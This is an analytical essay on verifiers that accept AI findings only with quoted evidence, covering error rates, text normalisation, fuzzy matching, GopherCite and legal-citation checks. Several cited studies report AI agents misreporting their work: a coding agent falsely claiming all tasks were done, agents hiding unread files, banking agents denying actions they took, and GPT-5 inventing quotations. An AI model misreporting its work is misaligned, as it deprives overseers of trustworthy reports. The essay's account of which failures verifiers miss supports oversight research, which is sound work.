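# Verifiers that must quote evidence and reject by default: what they gain and what they discard

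## How a verifier that must quote evidence works, and how its errors are counted

An evidence-quoting verifier is a filter at the end of an automated review. A finder, today usually a large language model, reads some material (a doctor's note, a program, the log of an AI agent's work) and reports problems or makes claims about it, which are called findings. The verifier, which may be a second model, an ordinary program or a person, accepts a finding only when words copied from the material show that it is true, and rejects everything else. Designers add this step because finders over-report and because people can check a quotation quickly.

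AI does the searching mostly because people don't have enough time. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, recommends using AI tools to read the transcripts (the full logs) of agent tests, because manual review can take prohibitively long and spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a pipeline of this sort over 20,574 logged sessions between software developers and coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. In one session, a developer asked the agent to go through "task 211" item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent answered that "10/10 tasks are in place and the functional chain is complete". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because there was no column named extra_ips.

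The finder, a language model reading the whole session, wrote this up as a premature claim of completion and attached the messages as quotations, each with its turn number (a turn is one message). The next step is the quote match, a mechanical test of whether the quoted words occur in the source. Tang and colleagues left this to two human annotators, who later checked 200 of the accepted findings and found every quotation word for word in its session. The last step is the support judgement, the decision whether a genuine quotation shows what the finding says. A second model pass saw only the written-up finding with its quotations and had to answer VALID or INVALID. This case is easy because the error message contradicts the agent's claim. For hard cases, the prompt sets a default: "If you genuinely cannot tell, use `INVALID`".

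If the developer had closed the session before trying to add the address, the agent's claim would still be false and the quotation would still match. But the log would contain no evidence that the claim was false, so the verifier would reject a true finding.

Across the whole collection, the second pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 findings. The annotators judged 93% of their sample of kept findings genuine.

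### Three parts, often tested one at a time

The quote match, the support judgement and default rejection do different work, and results for one of them carry over poorly to the others.

A program can check whether a quotation appears in the evidence without interpreting it. In *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents that answer financial questions, a model copies out a quotation for every number in a calculation, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the evidence and contains the number. If either check fails, the program discards the quotation, and the system abstains if it lacks the required evidence. This process rejects every invented quotation, but the model can still misread a genuine one, for instance by assigning a figure to the wrong year. *FinVerify* does not separately measure the effect of such misreadings.

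A model can quote its source accurately and still often fail to support its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen language models 222 clinical questions, with four medical guidelines as the source, and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In most of the other cases, the quotation supported some details of a sentence but not others. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A verifier that judged each claim by its original quotation would therefore have rejected nearly half of this model's claims because of a badly chosen passage.

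*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests how much parts of one verifier, Sauron, contribute to its accuracy. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. It checks exact claims (such as that a stored savings goal is $20,000) with a program, and sends interpretive ones to a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. On 860 criteria the full system scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall (both defined in the next part). Without the separate model the score fell by 0.03. Sending exact claims to that model instead of the program did not change the score, though the test contained fairly few such claims. This suggests that the accuracy comes from judging whether the passage supports the claim, at least when a strong model does the judging.

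Under default rejection, a verifier rejects any finding that has been neither proved nor disproved. This can make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the findings are failures or successes. Tang and colleagues' verifier checks reported failures and drops any it can't prove, which makes the agent look better. Sauron checks for success, so if its budget runs out before it has settled a criterion, it records the criterion as unmet, which makes the agent look worse.

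Some systems can also abstain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses separate rules for matching quotes, for an auditor's admission of evidence and for abstention, and a hearing that admits no finding gives no verdict on the claim. How a pipeline records abstentions can affect its measured recall. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) show with a simple model that measured recall drops if test software records an attack on an AI system as failed whenever the scorer could not evaluate the reply. They expect the unscoreable replies to include a disproportionate number of the severe ones.

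### Counting the errors

Precision is the share of accepted findings that are true. Recall is the share of true findings that the verifier accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false findings that it accepts. Write π for the share of true findings among everything the finder proposes, R for recall and F for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of accepted findings that are true, so it depends on the finder as much as on the verifier. Noumi and colleagues assume that a scorer has 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate, and that 5% of the cases it scores are genuine. Its precision is then 14%, so about six of every seven reports are false.

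Recall hides a mixture. A localised failure is one that a single short passage is enough to show. A diffuse failure becomes visible only when someone reads many passages, turns or records together. If localised failures make up a share q of the true findings, and the verifier accepts a fraction r_L of them and a fraction r_D of the diffuse ones, then

recall = q·r_L + (1 − q)·r_D

In an invented example, a finder proposes 1,000 findings, of which 200 are true (140 localised and 60 diffuse). The verifier accepts 90% of the localised findings, 15% of the diffuse ones and 5% of the false ones.

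| | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, localised | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| True, diffuse | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| False | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |

Without the filter, precision is 20%. With it, 135 of 175 accepted findings are true, or 77%. Recall is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 67.5%. Many teams would accept losing a third of the true findings to get a report that people can use. The filter also changes the mix of findings, which is harder to defend. Diffuse failures, which are spread over many turns, were 30% of the true findings before the filter and are 9 of 135 after it, about 7%. Anyone who reads only the accepted findings will conclude that diffuse failures are rare and will spend the repair budget elsewhere.

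An ordinary test may never reveal that the verifier misses nearly all the diffuse failures. If the people who build the test set label only failures for which they can quote a passage, the set contains only localised failures, and the verifier scores 90% recall. If they also mark the 60 diffuse findings as false because they have no quotation, a better verifier can score lower. Suppose a second verifier accepts 36 of the 60 and is otherwise the same. Its real precision is 80% (162 of 202) and its recall is 81%, but its measured precision would be 62%, compared with 72% for the first verifier.

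Tang and colleagues tried to measure what their pipeline missed. Two annotators rated its coverage of 30 sessions at 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. But they were rating how many valid episodes it caught, and an episode is valid in that study only if the log shows the developer objecting. A failure that the developer never noticed, or silently repaired, could therefore hardly lower the rating.

Recall also has to be reported with the false alarm rate, because a judge that flagged a third of all runs at random would catch about a third of the faulty ones. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only a customer-service agent's goal and final reply had a false alarm rate of 33%, even though its prompt said that being unable to verify something is not evidence against it.

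All these figures can change with the verifier's operating point, the balance it strikes between false alarms and misses, even if its ability to tell true from false (its discrimination) stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the two separately using signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and they were always shown the review that exposed any error. The experiment varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation and whether each review was labelled with the name of its restaurant. The models caught nearly every error in all conditions. When the reviews were not labelled, though, a detailed account raised the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%. (Chen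 and colleagues call these false alarms because they count a rejection as the positive result, but in the terms used here they are misses.) Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while measured discrimination stayed roughly level.

Labelling each review with its restaurant removed many of the wrong rejections. In about half of those that remained, the model's stated reason was that no review positively confirmed some criterion. It was rejecting by default, treating "not proven" as "wrong", though no one had told it to.

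Prompt wording has a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching from a basic prompt to a long one with more context cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% at comparable accuracy. So when a team reports that a stricter verifier raised precision, the verifier may judge more accurately or may just accept less, and it's impossible to tell which from precision alone.

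### Which true findings are at risk

Omissions are the clearest case because when something is missing, such as a symptom from a doctor's note, there is nothing to quote. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a subtler omission, in which an agent leaves some files unread and submits a report without admitting this or claiming to have read everything. The report may contain no false statement about coverage. The judge could label the omission because it also received a mechanical record of which files had reached the agent.

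Tang and colleagues' verifier had no complete record of what the agents did. The largest group of its rejections, 35.68% or about 4,900 findings, were claims that an agent had not carried out some action. The reason for rejecting them is sound, since many coding tools display file edits and commands outside the chat, and an action missing from the log may still have happened. But some agents may have skipped the work, and the study didn't count how many of these findings were true.

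Diffuse failures leave plenty of relevant text, but no single passage is enough to show the failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated checks on a food-ordering agent with exhaustive human reading of its conversations. In one batch, the checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that people found. The built-in judge did moderately well on faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did poorly on phantom items in the shopping cart and worse on orders that went through without a clear confirmation.

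Nine faults at one company is a small sample, and much of the loss was unrelated to the judge's ability to detect problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about cart or confirmation problems, and 113 of them were recorded as "brand voice" because the scoring form had no better category. The gate that decided pass or fail did not use the scores. The study is good evidence that a pipeline can lose diffuse failures, but weaker evidence that a model cannot detect them.

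Question answering over long conversations shows a similar pattern, though this is only an analogy. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested memory systems for language models. The best system answered 92.1% of questions correctly when the evidence was in one turn and 81.0% when it was spread over three or more. Another system's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.8%. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes a related problem in which judges struggle to locate errors in agent logs when the evidence is scattered across a run.

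To show that two distant passages contradict each other, a verifier must quote both, because neither looks wrong alone. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, an agent's saved report puts a month's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved earlier gives $1,832.48. A verifier can catch such cases if its designers make it compare sources. When the planted fault was a mismatch between the agent's claims and the final state of its workspace, Sauron's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 0.90. For Gandalf, a rival judge, the difference was −0.27 even with the full log, so it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

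Paraphrased evidence fails the quote match even when the source supports the claim. The messages about task 211 were in Chinese, but Tang and colleagues print them in English, so a program that searched the original log for the English words would find nothing. Much smaller changes can also make a strict search fail, as happened in *TenetBench* (2026) when the judge left out formatting marks or shortened a passage.

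A verifier may also lack the evidence it needs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested AI agents on banking conduct rules and found 287 episodes with a violation. In 26.1% of them, two model judges agreed that the agent's message to the customer denied the action the agent had just taken. A verifier that saw only the messages would find a correct-sounding refusal to quote. Evidence can be lost when software turns the log into text for the judge. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) points out that an agent may leave its message empty and put the action in a structured tool-call field, so the software has to include that field. Some errors aren't stated in the text, such as a wrong unit or a leak of test data into training. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judge a working computer because these may show up only when the judge recalculates a number.

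The evidence a verifier has access to may matter more than any refinement of the quotation rule. When Sanayei and colleagues hid the log from Sauron and gave it only the final state, its score fell by 0.15, five times as much as when they removed the support judgement on interpretive claims.

### When rejecting by default pays

Whether to reject an unproven finding depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Let p be the probability that a finding is true, C_false the cost of accepting a false finding and C_miss the cost of rejecting a true one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then costs (1 − p)·C_false on average, and rejecting costs p·C_miss. Accepting is cheaper when

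p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This threshold need not be one half. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

In the invented example, 65 of the 825 rejected findings, or 7.9%, are true. Suppose each false finding wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and each missed true one takes three hours to repair later. Reviewing the rejected findings then saves time if more than 10/190 of them, about 5%, are true. Default rejection is therefore the wrong policy here, because reading the false findings would take 127 hours and repairing the missed ones would take 195. If each miss takes only one hour to repair, the threshold rises to 14% and default rejection is right.

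Setting a separate default for each kind of finding saves reviewing effort that a single default would waste. Suppose that 190 of the 760 false findings in the pile also allege something spread over many turns. Then 51 of the 241 many-turn findings are true, or 21%, while only 14 of the other 584 are. At either price, the many-turn findings are worth reading and a reviewer can ignore the rest. This doesn't require a better verifier, only a note of what kind of failure each finding alleges.

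Reports on real pipelines seldom include the numbers needed for this calculation, but two of these studies come close. When Tang and colleagues cut the list of grounds for rejection from their prompt and kept only the core criterion, the verifier accepted 74% of findings, up from 56%. They read 30 of the newly accepted findings and judged 27 false. At that rate, the looser prompt is better only if a missed failure is more than nine times as bad as a false report, though with so small a sample the break-even ratio could plausibly be from about three to twenty-eight. Their strictness looks right for a survey of common failures, but it might not be for a search for rare and destructive actions. Chen and colleagues calculated that the extra suspicion their detailed accounts provoked was worthwhile only if accepting an error was about fifteen times as bad as rejecting correct work.

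The rule needs a probability, but a verifier that answers only VALID or INVALID doesn't provide one. If it is told to reject when it can't tell, it marks a finding with an even chance of being true INVALID, just like one that is almost certainly false. Adding a confidence score helps with some models. Of the five that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B reported clearly lower confidence when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation than when it rightly accepted one (75.6 against 91.3 out of 100). Qwen3-Next 80B, the model most prone to wrong rejections, reported nearly the same confidence in both cases (94.4 and 94.9).

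## Exact text matching: the TenetBench ethics judge

The quote match is the easiest of a verifier's three parts to automate, and *TenetBench* measured it on more than a thousand verdicts. The benchmark tests whether language models will help professionals break their own codes of ethics. Each of its 3,433 Russian-language requests conflicts with a clause in one of fifteen codes, such as those for notaries, auditors and nurses. The requests read like ordinary office work, such as a procurement officer asking the model to justify a choice of supplier. Each is paired with a harmless request set in the same scenario, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

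Another language model judges the answers. It reads the clause, the scenario, the request and the answer, and records whether the answer carries out the request, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. When it finds a conflict, it must also quote the exact words in the answer that show it, if there are any.

The researchers searched for the quoted words only after the judge had finished, and they kept every verdict. *TenetBench* therefore tested quote matching without default rejection, which makes it possible to count the verdicts that a rejecting verifier would have discarded.

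### What a strict search would have discarded

The check covered 1,343 verdicts that an answer had violated a prohibition, a clause that forbids some act. Each verdict came with a quotation.

| Quoted fragment | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in the answer character for character | 837 | 62.3% |
| Differs only in markdown formatting | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
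| Does not occur in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Chatbots format text with Markdown, a set of symbols such as asterisks for bold type. The judge usually left these symbols out when it copied a passage, so a strict search missed 288 quotations that a reader would have recognised.

A verifier that required an exact quote match and rejected by default would have discarded 506 verdicts. In 421 of them, or five in six, the quoted text came from the answer. That count generously includes 133 shortened or reordered quotations, although cutting or rearranging a sentence can change its meaning. If only quotations that differ in formatting count, the share is 57%. The other 85 verdicts, whose quotations are missing from the answer, may also be correct, since a judge can recognise a violation and then misquote it.

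Before collecting any answers, the researchers declared that at least 95% of the quotations should be traceable. Under the strict rule, 62.3% were. Ignoring markdown raises the figure to 83.8%, and also counting partial matches raises it to 93.7%, which is 18 quotations short of the threshold. In the smaller set of verdicts that the researchers released, the same lenient count gives 95.1% of 1,120 quotations, one more quotation than needed to pass. The result depends mostly on whether a shortened or reordered quotation counts as a quotation. *TenetBench* reports the check as not met under the declared rule, which seems right, because a reordered sentence isn't verbatim.

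None of these figures measures whether the quoted fragment proves the violation. Specialists who checked the judge's verdicts agreed closely with it on whether an answer broke the clause (0.915 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), but they rated the whole answer, not the fragment. A judge that reached the right verdict but quoted an irrelevant sentence from the answer would pass both the text match and the specialists' check.

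Some evidence also suggests that the verdicts depended on more than the text of the answer. The judge's prompt included two fields describing how the researchers had designed the request to threaten the clause. When the researchers removed those fields and reran 700 cases, a net 6% of the verdicts changed from violation to no violation. The specialists had seen the same fields, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule out that the fields influenced both.

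The check was also easier than it would be in most real reviews. The researchers used a clause only if an answer's text could violate it, which excluded duties that a professional breaks by acting, or failing to act, afterwards. They read 745 clauses by hand and found that only 155 met this condition. About half of the 745 stated no concrete duty, and a text could violate roughly two in five of the rest. The quotation check then left out obligations, which accounted for 130 of the 279 conflicting requests put to each model. Professionals often breach obligations by omission, for example by giving one total in a client statement where the code requires separate items.

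### What normalisation changes

The 288 formatting failures are cheap to fix. Normalisation rewrites both the quotation and the source into a common plain form before a program compares them. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model drafts this sentence for an auditor:

> We \*\*guarantee\*\* a clean report — whatever the “new inspectors” find.

The judge copies it as:

> We guarantee a clean report - whatever the "new inspectors" find.

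A strict search fails at the first asterisk. If the program strips the asterisks, turns the long dash into a hyphen and straightens the curly quotation marks, the two sentences become identical. Each step also discards information that occasionally matters.

| Step | What the program does | What it can let in |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Turns line breaks and repeated spaces into one space | The end of one list item and the start of the next, read as a single sentence |
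| Letter case | Makes everything lower case | "US" matched with "us" |
| Quotation marks and dashes | Replaces typographic variants with one plain form | Very little, unless the program deletes dashes, which turns "10–20" into "1020" |
| Special characters | Replaces variants with ordinary letters and digits | "10²" matched with "102" |
| Markup | Removes symbols for bold type, bullets and tables | Crossed-out words matched as if they still stood; "2\*3\*4" matched with "234" |
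| Ellipses | Accepts a quotation with a gap in it | A dropped "not", or two distant phrases joined together |

Most of these risks are small in ordinary prose, but the right steps depend on the material. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) strips the underscores that mark italics in digital copies of books. In a software log, underscores can be part of a name, so removing them could make two different names match.

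How much normalisation recovers depends on the model that does the quoting. Zhang and colleagues, who normalised both the clinical guidelines and the quotations from them, found that 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched exactly before normalisation. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 44.8% did, and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. A rule requiring exact matches would therefore have rejected almost none of the larger model's usable quotations, but about a third of the smaller model's.

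In a PDF, line breaks, hyphenation and superscripts can also disrupt the stored text even when the page looks normal. In *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find 18,580 evidence quotations in 1,020 chemistry papers. An ordinary text search found 43.6% of them. Normalisation followed by approximate matching found 92.6%, with normalisation accounting for more of the gain. People who inspected the highlighted passages judged 91.9% of all the quotations to be correctly and completely marked, so the looser search produced few false matches.

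Ellipses need more care than the other steps. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the same order. They ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two fragments to remain. If a guideline reads "Clinicians should not routinely prescribe aspirin to healthy adults", the quotation "Clinicians should … prescribe aspirin to healthy adults" passes, although it reverses the advice. The rule as they describe it also sets no limit on the gap between fragments, so they could come from opposite ends of a section.

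*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, includes lawyers' conventions for altered quotations in its instructions. An ellipsis may only replace words between the quoted parts, and each quoted part must appear verbatim in the court's opinion. The search skips words with bracketed changes, such as "[W]here". These rules catch reordering and invented words, but they don't catch the aspirin example, because an ellipsis may omit "not routinely". It would be safer to limit the gap to a few words and show the omitted text to whoever judges whether the quotation supports the claim.

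### Approximate matching and the missing "not"

Shortened and reordered quotations usually need fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation if it is similar enough to some passage in the source. One common score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether a research paper's ideas are new, uses this ratio to check quotations from earlier work. It also halves its final confidence score when the matching pieces are not close together, which gives some protection against quotations that join distant phrases. If the system judges that earlier work refutes a claim of novelty but has no verified quotation, it automatically changes the judgement to "cannot refute". The similarity threshold therefore determines which refutations are kept and which are rejected by default.

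Such scores give every word the same weight, so a quotation can change the source's meaning and still score highly. If a source sentence has twenty words and the quotation drops only "not", the score is 2 × 19/39, or 0.97. If the quotation keeps all twenty words but changes "20 mg" to "200 mg", the score is 0.95 (counting "20" and "mg" as separate words). Both would pass almost any threshold loose enough to be useful. *FinGREAT* (2026), which matches quotations from company filings at a threshold of 0.80, acknowledges that its score measures overlap in wording and not whether the meaning or the numbers agree.

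Short quotations are no safer. Liu and colleagues' approximate search divides the number of words that match in order by the length of the longer text, and accepts scores of 0.8 or more. "You may share patient records" would match "You may not share patient records" with a score of 5/6, or 0.83. This does little harm in their system, which highlights the match on the original page, where the reader will see the "not". A verifier that accepted findings based on the same score would not have a reader to catch the error.

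A simple rule can catch some of these errors. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a platform that uses language models to imitate survey respondents and matches their replies to the permitted answers. The platform blocks a fuzzy match when one text contains a negation that the other lacks, or when similar words have opposing prefixes, as in "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". A researcher then accepts or rejects the proposed matches. The platform applies the rule to short survey labels, but a verifier could run the same test on quotations and add one for numbers. The verifier would still miss reversals that contain no negation, such as "before" for "after".

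Loosening the match can change how much a pipeline discards, but the source of the quotations also matters. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a system for checking scientific citations, asks a model to pick out evidence sentences, then tries an exact match, a substring match and finally a comparison of shared words. Fewer than 0.1% of the sentences fail all three. *ChemQuests* (2025), a collection of chemistry questions with answers drawn from papers, tried an exact match and then 80% similarity, and discarded 598 of 1,550 question-answer pairs. A manual review of a tenth of the surviving pairs put their accuracy above 95%. That figure estimates precision but doesn't show how many of the 598 discarded pairs were sound.

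Fuzzy matching is probably best used to find the passage, after which the model's version of it can be discarded. Liu and colleagues link every normalised character back to the original, so their program can compare simplified text without altering the source. A verifier built this way could tolerate a missing "not" in the quotation, because it would judge support from the source's sentence, which includes the "not". Fact-checking systems that check quotations in code could do the same.

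### Why models miscopy

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reproduce strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The models failed on many strings well within the length they can read, and did worse on more repetitive ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model finds its place by looking for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written, so it can continue from the wrong place when many stretches look alike. The strings were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that strong models copy medical prose almost perfectly. But tables and software logs are much more repetitive than prose.

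The way a passage is presented to the model may also affect how accurately the model copies it. Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, gave a small model the same answer in several formats and asked it to repeat the answer word for word, without varying the format required for the reply. The model copied the text exactly in 9 of 9 attempts when it stood on a bare line after a marker. When the text was in quotation marks or in a field in JSON, a common format for structured data, the model succeeded in 0 of 9 attempts in each case.

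This test made only nine attempts per format, on one model of about a billion parameters that was compressed to run on a laptop. The difference is too large to be luck in that setting, but it is weak evidence about larger models. Repetition caused an error here too. In one repetitive passage, the model changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory.

*TenetBench*'s judge had to write its verdicts in JSON, but the study did not compare this with another output format, so it doesn't show whether JSON contributed to the dropped formatting. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show this either, but it did test whether small models could copy a doctor's note exactly into a JSON field. When the prompt included worked examples, three models reached about 96% similarity, and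 the remaining differences seemed to be whitespace. Two others scored 49.5% and 31.9%, largely because they summarised the note instead of copying it. Evidently, some models can copy text accurately into JSON.

Hartnett and colleagues recommend that a finished product insert the note with a script, which would be faster and more consistent. A verifier could work similarly. The program would number the sentences of the source, the judge would return a number, and the program would copy out that sentence, so the quotation would always be genuine.

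## Quoted support for answers and citations: GopherCite and the tests of 2026

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built GopherCite, a question-answering system that could produce only genuine quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system backs each answer with one quotation from a web page that Google Search returned.

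GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It writes the answer, then the title of the page, then the quotation, separated by punctuation marks. Once it opens the quotation, the software lets it write only words that continue an exact passage of the page. Even without this restriction, about 75% of its quotations were perfect copies after a short round of training.

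Human raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters who needed any further information had to mark the answer unsupported, so rejection was the default for the support judgement.

Guaranteeing that quotations were genuine did little on its own to produce plausible and supported answers. Before any training for the task, Gopher, when restricted to genuine quotations, gave such answers to 20.7% of a set of questions asking for explanations. The figure was 42.1% when Gopher answered without quoting and a program then attached the most similar passage from the search results.

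Menick and colleagues also had raters judge answers already known to be correct, varying only the quotation. The 115 questions were short and factual, with answers in Wikipedia.

| Quotation attached to the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the right article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
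| A passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

A verifier with these raters' standards would have rejected about half of the correct answers if a simple program had picked the quotations, and one in six even if a person had picked them.

### What GopherCite gave up by declining

The raters also compared pairs of answers, and DeepMind used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Its input is the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. GopherCite generates up to 64 candidate answers and shows the one the reward model scores highest. If that score is below a chosen threshold, GopherCite can reply "I don't know" instead.

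When they had to answer every question, the best versions gave good answers (both plausible and supported) to 80% of the short factual questions and 67% of the requests for explanations. When they declined about 30% of the questions, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions they answered. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
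|---|---|---|
| Good answers when it attempts all 100 | 80 | 67 |
| Good answers when it attempts 70 | 63 | 56 |
| Good answers lost by declining | 17 | 11 |
| Bad answers removed by declining | 13 | 19 |

On the short factual questions, declining to answer discarded slightly more good answers than bad ones. Declining is still worthwhile if a bad answer does more than about 1.3 times the harm of a missing good one. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so these counts are approximate.

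The system declines questions by score alone, and the published results don't break down the declined questions by subject or type. True answers that need more than one quotation probably score low, because the reward model is given only one. Menick and colleagues give examples of claims that no short quotation can establish. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for instance, would require checking every president's occupations.

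For such negative claims they suggest debate, in which an opposing model looks for a counterexample. This reverses the default, since the verifier accepts the claim unless the opposing model quotes evidence against it. They did not test the idea.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer may still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Plain Gopher, which quoted nothing, was truthful 31.0% of the time, though it gave more uninformative answers.

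The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have helped. But the format also favours the false answer. Probably no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because it could quote an article debunking the ten-percent myth.

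### When the answer does not follow from the quotation

GopherCite chooses its quotation after it has written the answer. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, finds a similar weakness in newer models, which produce an answer and a citation together without anything to ensure that the answer follows from the quotation.

The study measures how much an outsider can infer about a company from its public documents. Al Ameen gave four language models the complete public records of sixteen invented firms and asked 128 questions about each firm's private affairs. The models had to answer only from the records, quote them exactly and say when the evidence was insufficient. In a blind audit, a judge read each answer with its cited records and decided whether the citation established the answer.

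| Model | Answers with only verbatim quotations | Precision of those answers | Cited answers with a non-verbatim quotation | Correct, verbatim-quoted answers that the citation established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 73% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 204 | 56% | 30% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 233 | 49% | 8% | 30% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 397 | 50% | 21% | 27% |

A quote match would have removed up to 30% of a model's cited answers, and about half of what remained would still have been wrong for three of the four models. (The precision figures leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't settle.)

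Many of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The questions include whether an acquisition is pending or a funding round is in preparation. For most firms the answer is no, so a model that guesses "no" is usually right. The model must also quote something, but firms don't announce that they are not being acquired. One answer cited a sentence about last year's accounts to show that no funding round was in preparation. Rejecting that answer lowers measured recall without depriving the reader of any useful evidence.

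A required quotation is a far better sign of support when a single passage contains the answer. Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated the answers to some of the questions in plain prose, then reran the models. Among correct answers with verbatim quotations, the share whose citation established the answer rose to 90% for Gemini, 74% for Mistral and Gemma, and 48% for Llama.

Al Ameen's own system instead extracts passages first, then computes an answer from them using a fixed rule. A program can rerun the rule to confirm that the answer follows. The system certified answers to only 54 of 2,048 questions. The scoring program could settle 45 of those answers, and 42 were correct. Al Ameen had read the sixteen firms' records many times while building the system. When another model restated 233 planted facts in unfamiliar wording, the system recovered 38 of them, with no wrong answers. Adding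 a component trained to read ordinary prose raised this to 64, with 6 wrong answers.

An answer can also be wrong because the rule used to derive it from the quotation is bad. One of the firms had sent salary letters to "around 400 of the team", and the system reported 400 as its total headcount. The true figure was 450, but rerunning the rule gave 400 again.

Al Ameen proposes testing language models by asking each question again with only the quotation visible and counting the answers that no longer follow. The test would need one extra call per answer, and a verifier could use it to judge whether a quotation supports an answer.

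### Verifiers that invent the evidence

American lawyers support legal arguments by citing past court decisions, often with page numbers. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A database search can reveal that a case doesn't exist, but not whether a real case supports the lawyer's claim about it.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models can judge if a cited source supports the passage that cites it. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them, so that they pointed to an unrelated case or to the wrong page of the right case. Verma then gave the models the lawyer's or judge's passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page.

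Fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93–100% of the citations to unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same area of law, and the models tended to accept that overlap as support.

For about two-thirds of the swapped pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One passage quoted a court on the need to read statements in context, but the swapped page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a quotation, "we must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", which would give a lawyer reading the explanation little reason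 to open the page.

Most of the passages with swapped pages quoted the cited court. In 92% of the quoting passages that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so a mechanical text search would have caught the error with very little computation.

A program can look for the words that the brief attributes to the court, as the 92% measures, or for the words that the verifier relies on, if the verifier has to copy them into a separate field. Verma's models only had to give a short rationale. Verma also didn't run a text search on the valid citations, so we don't know how many genuine quotations it would have rejected.

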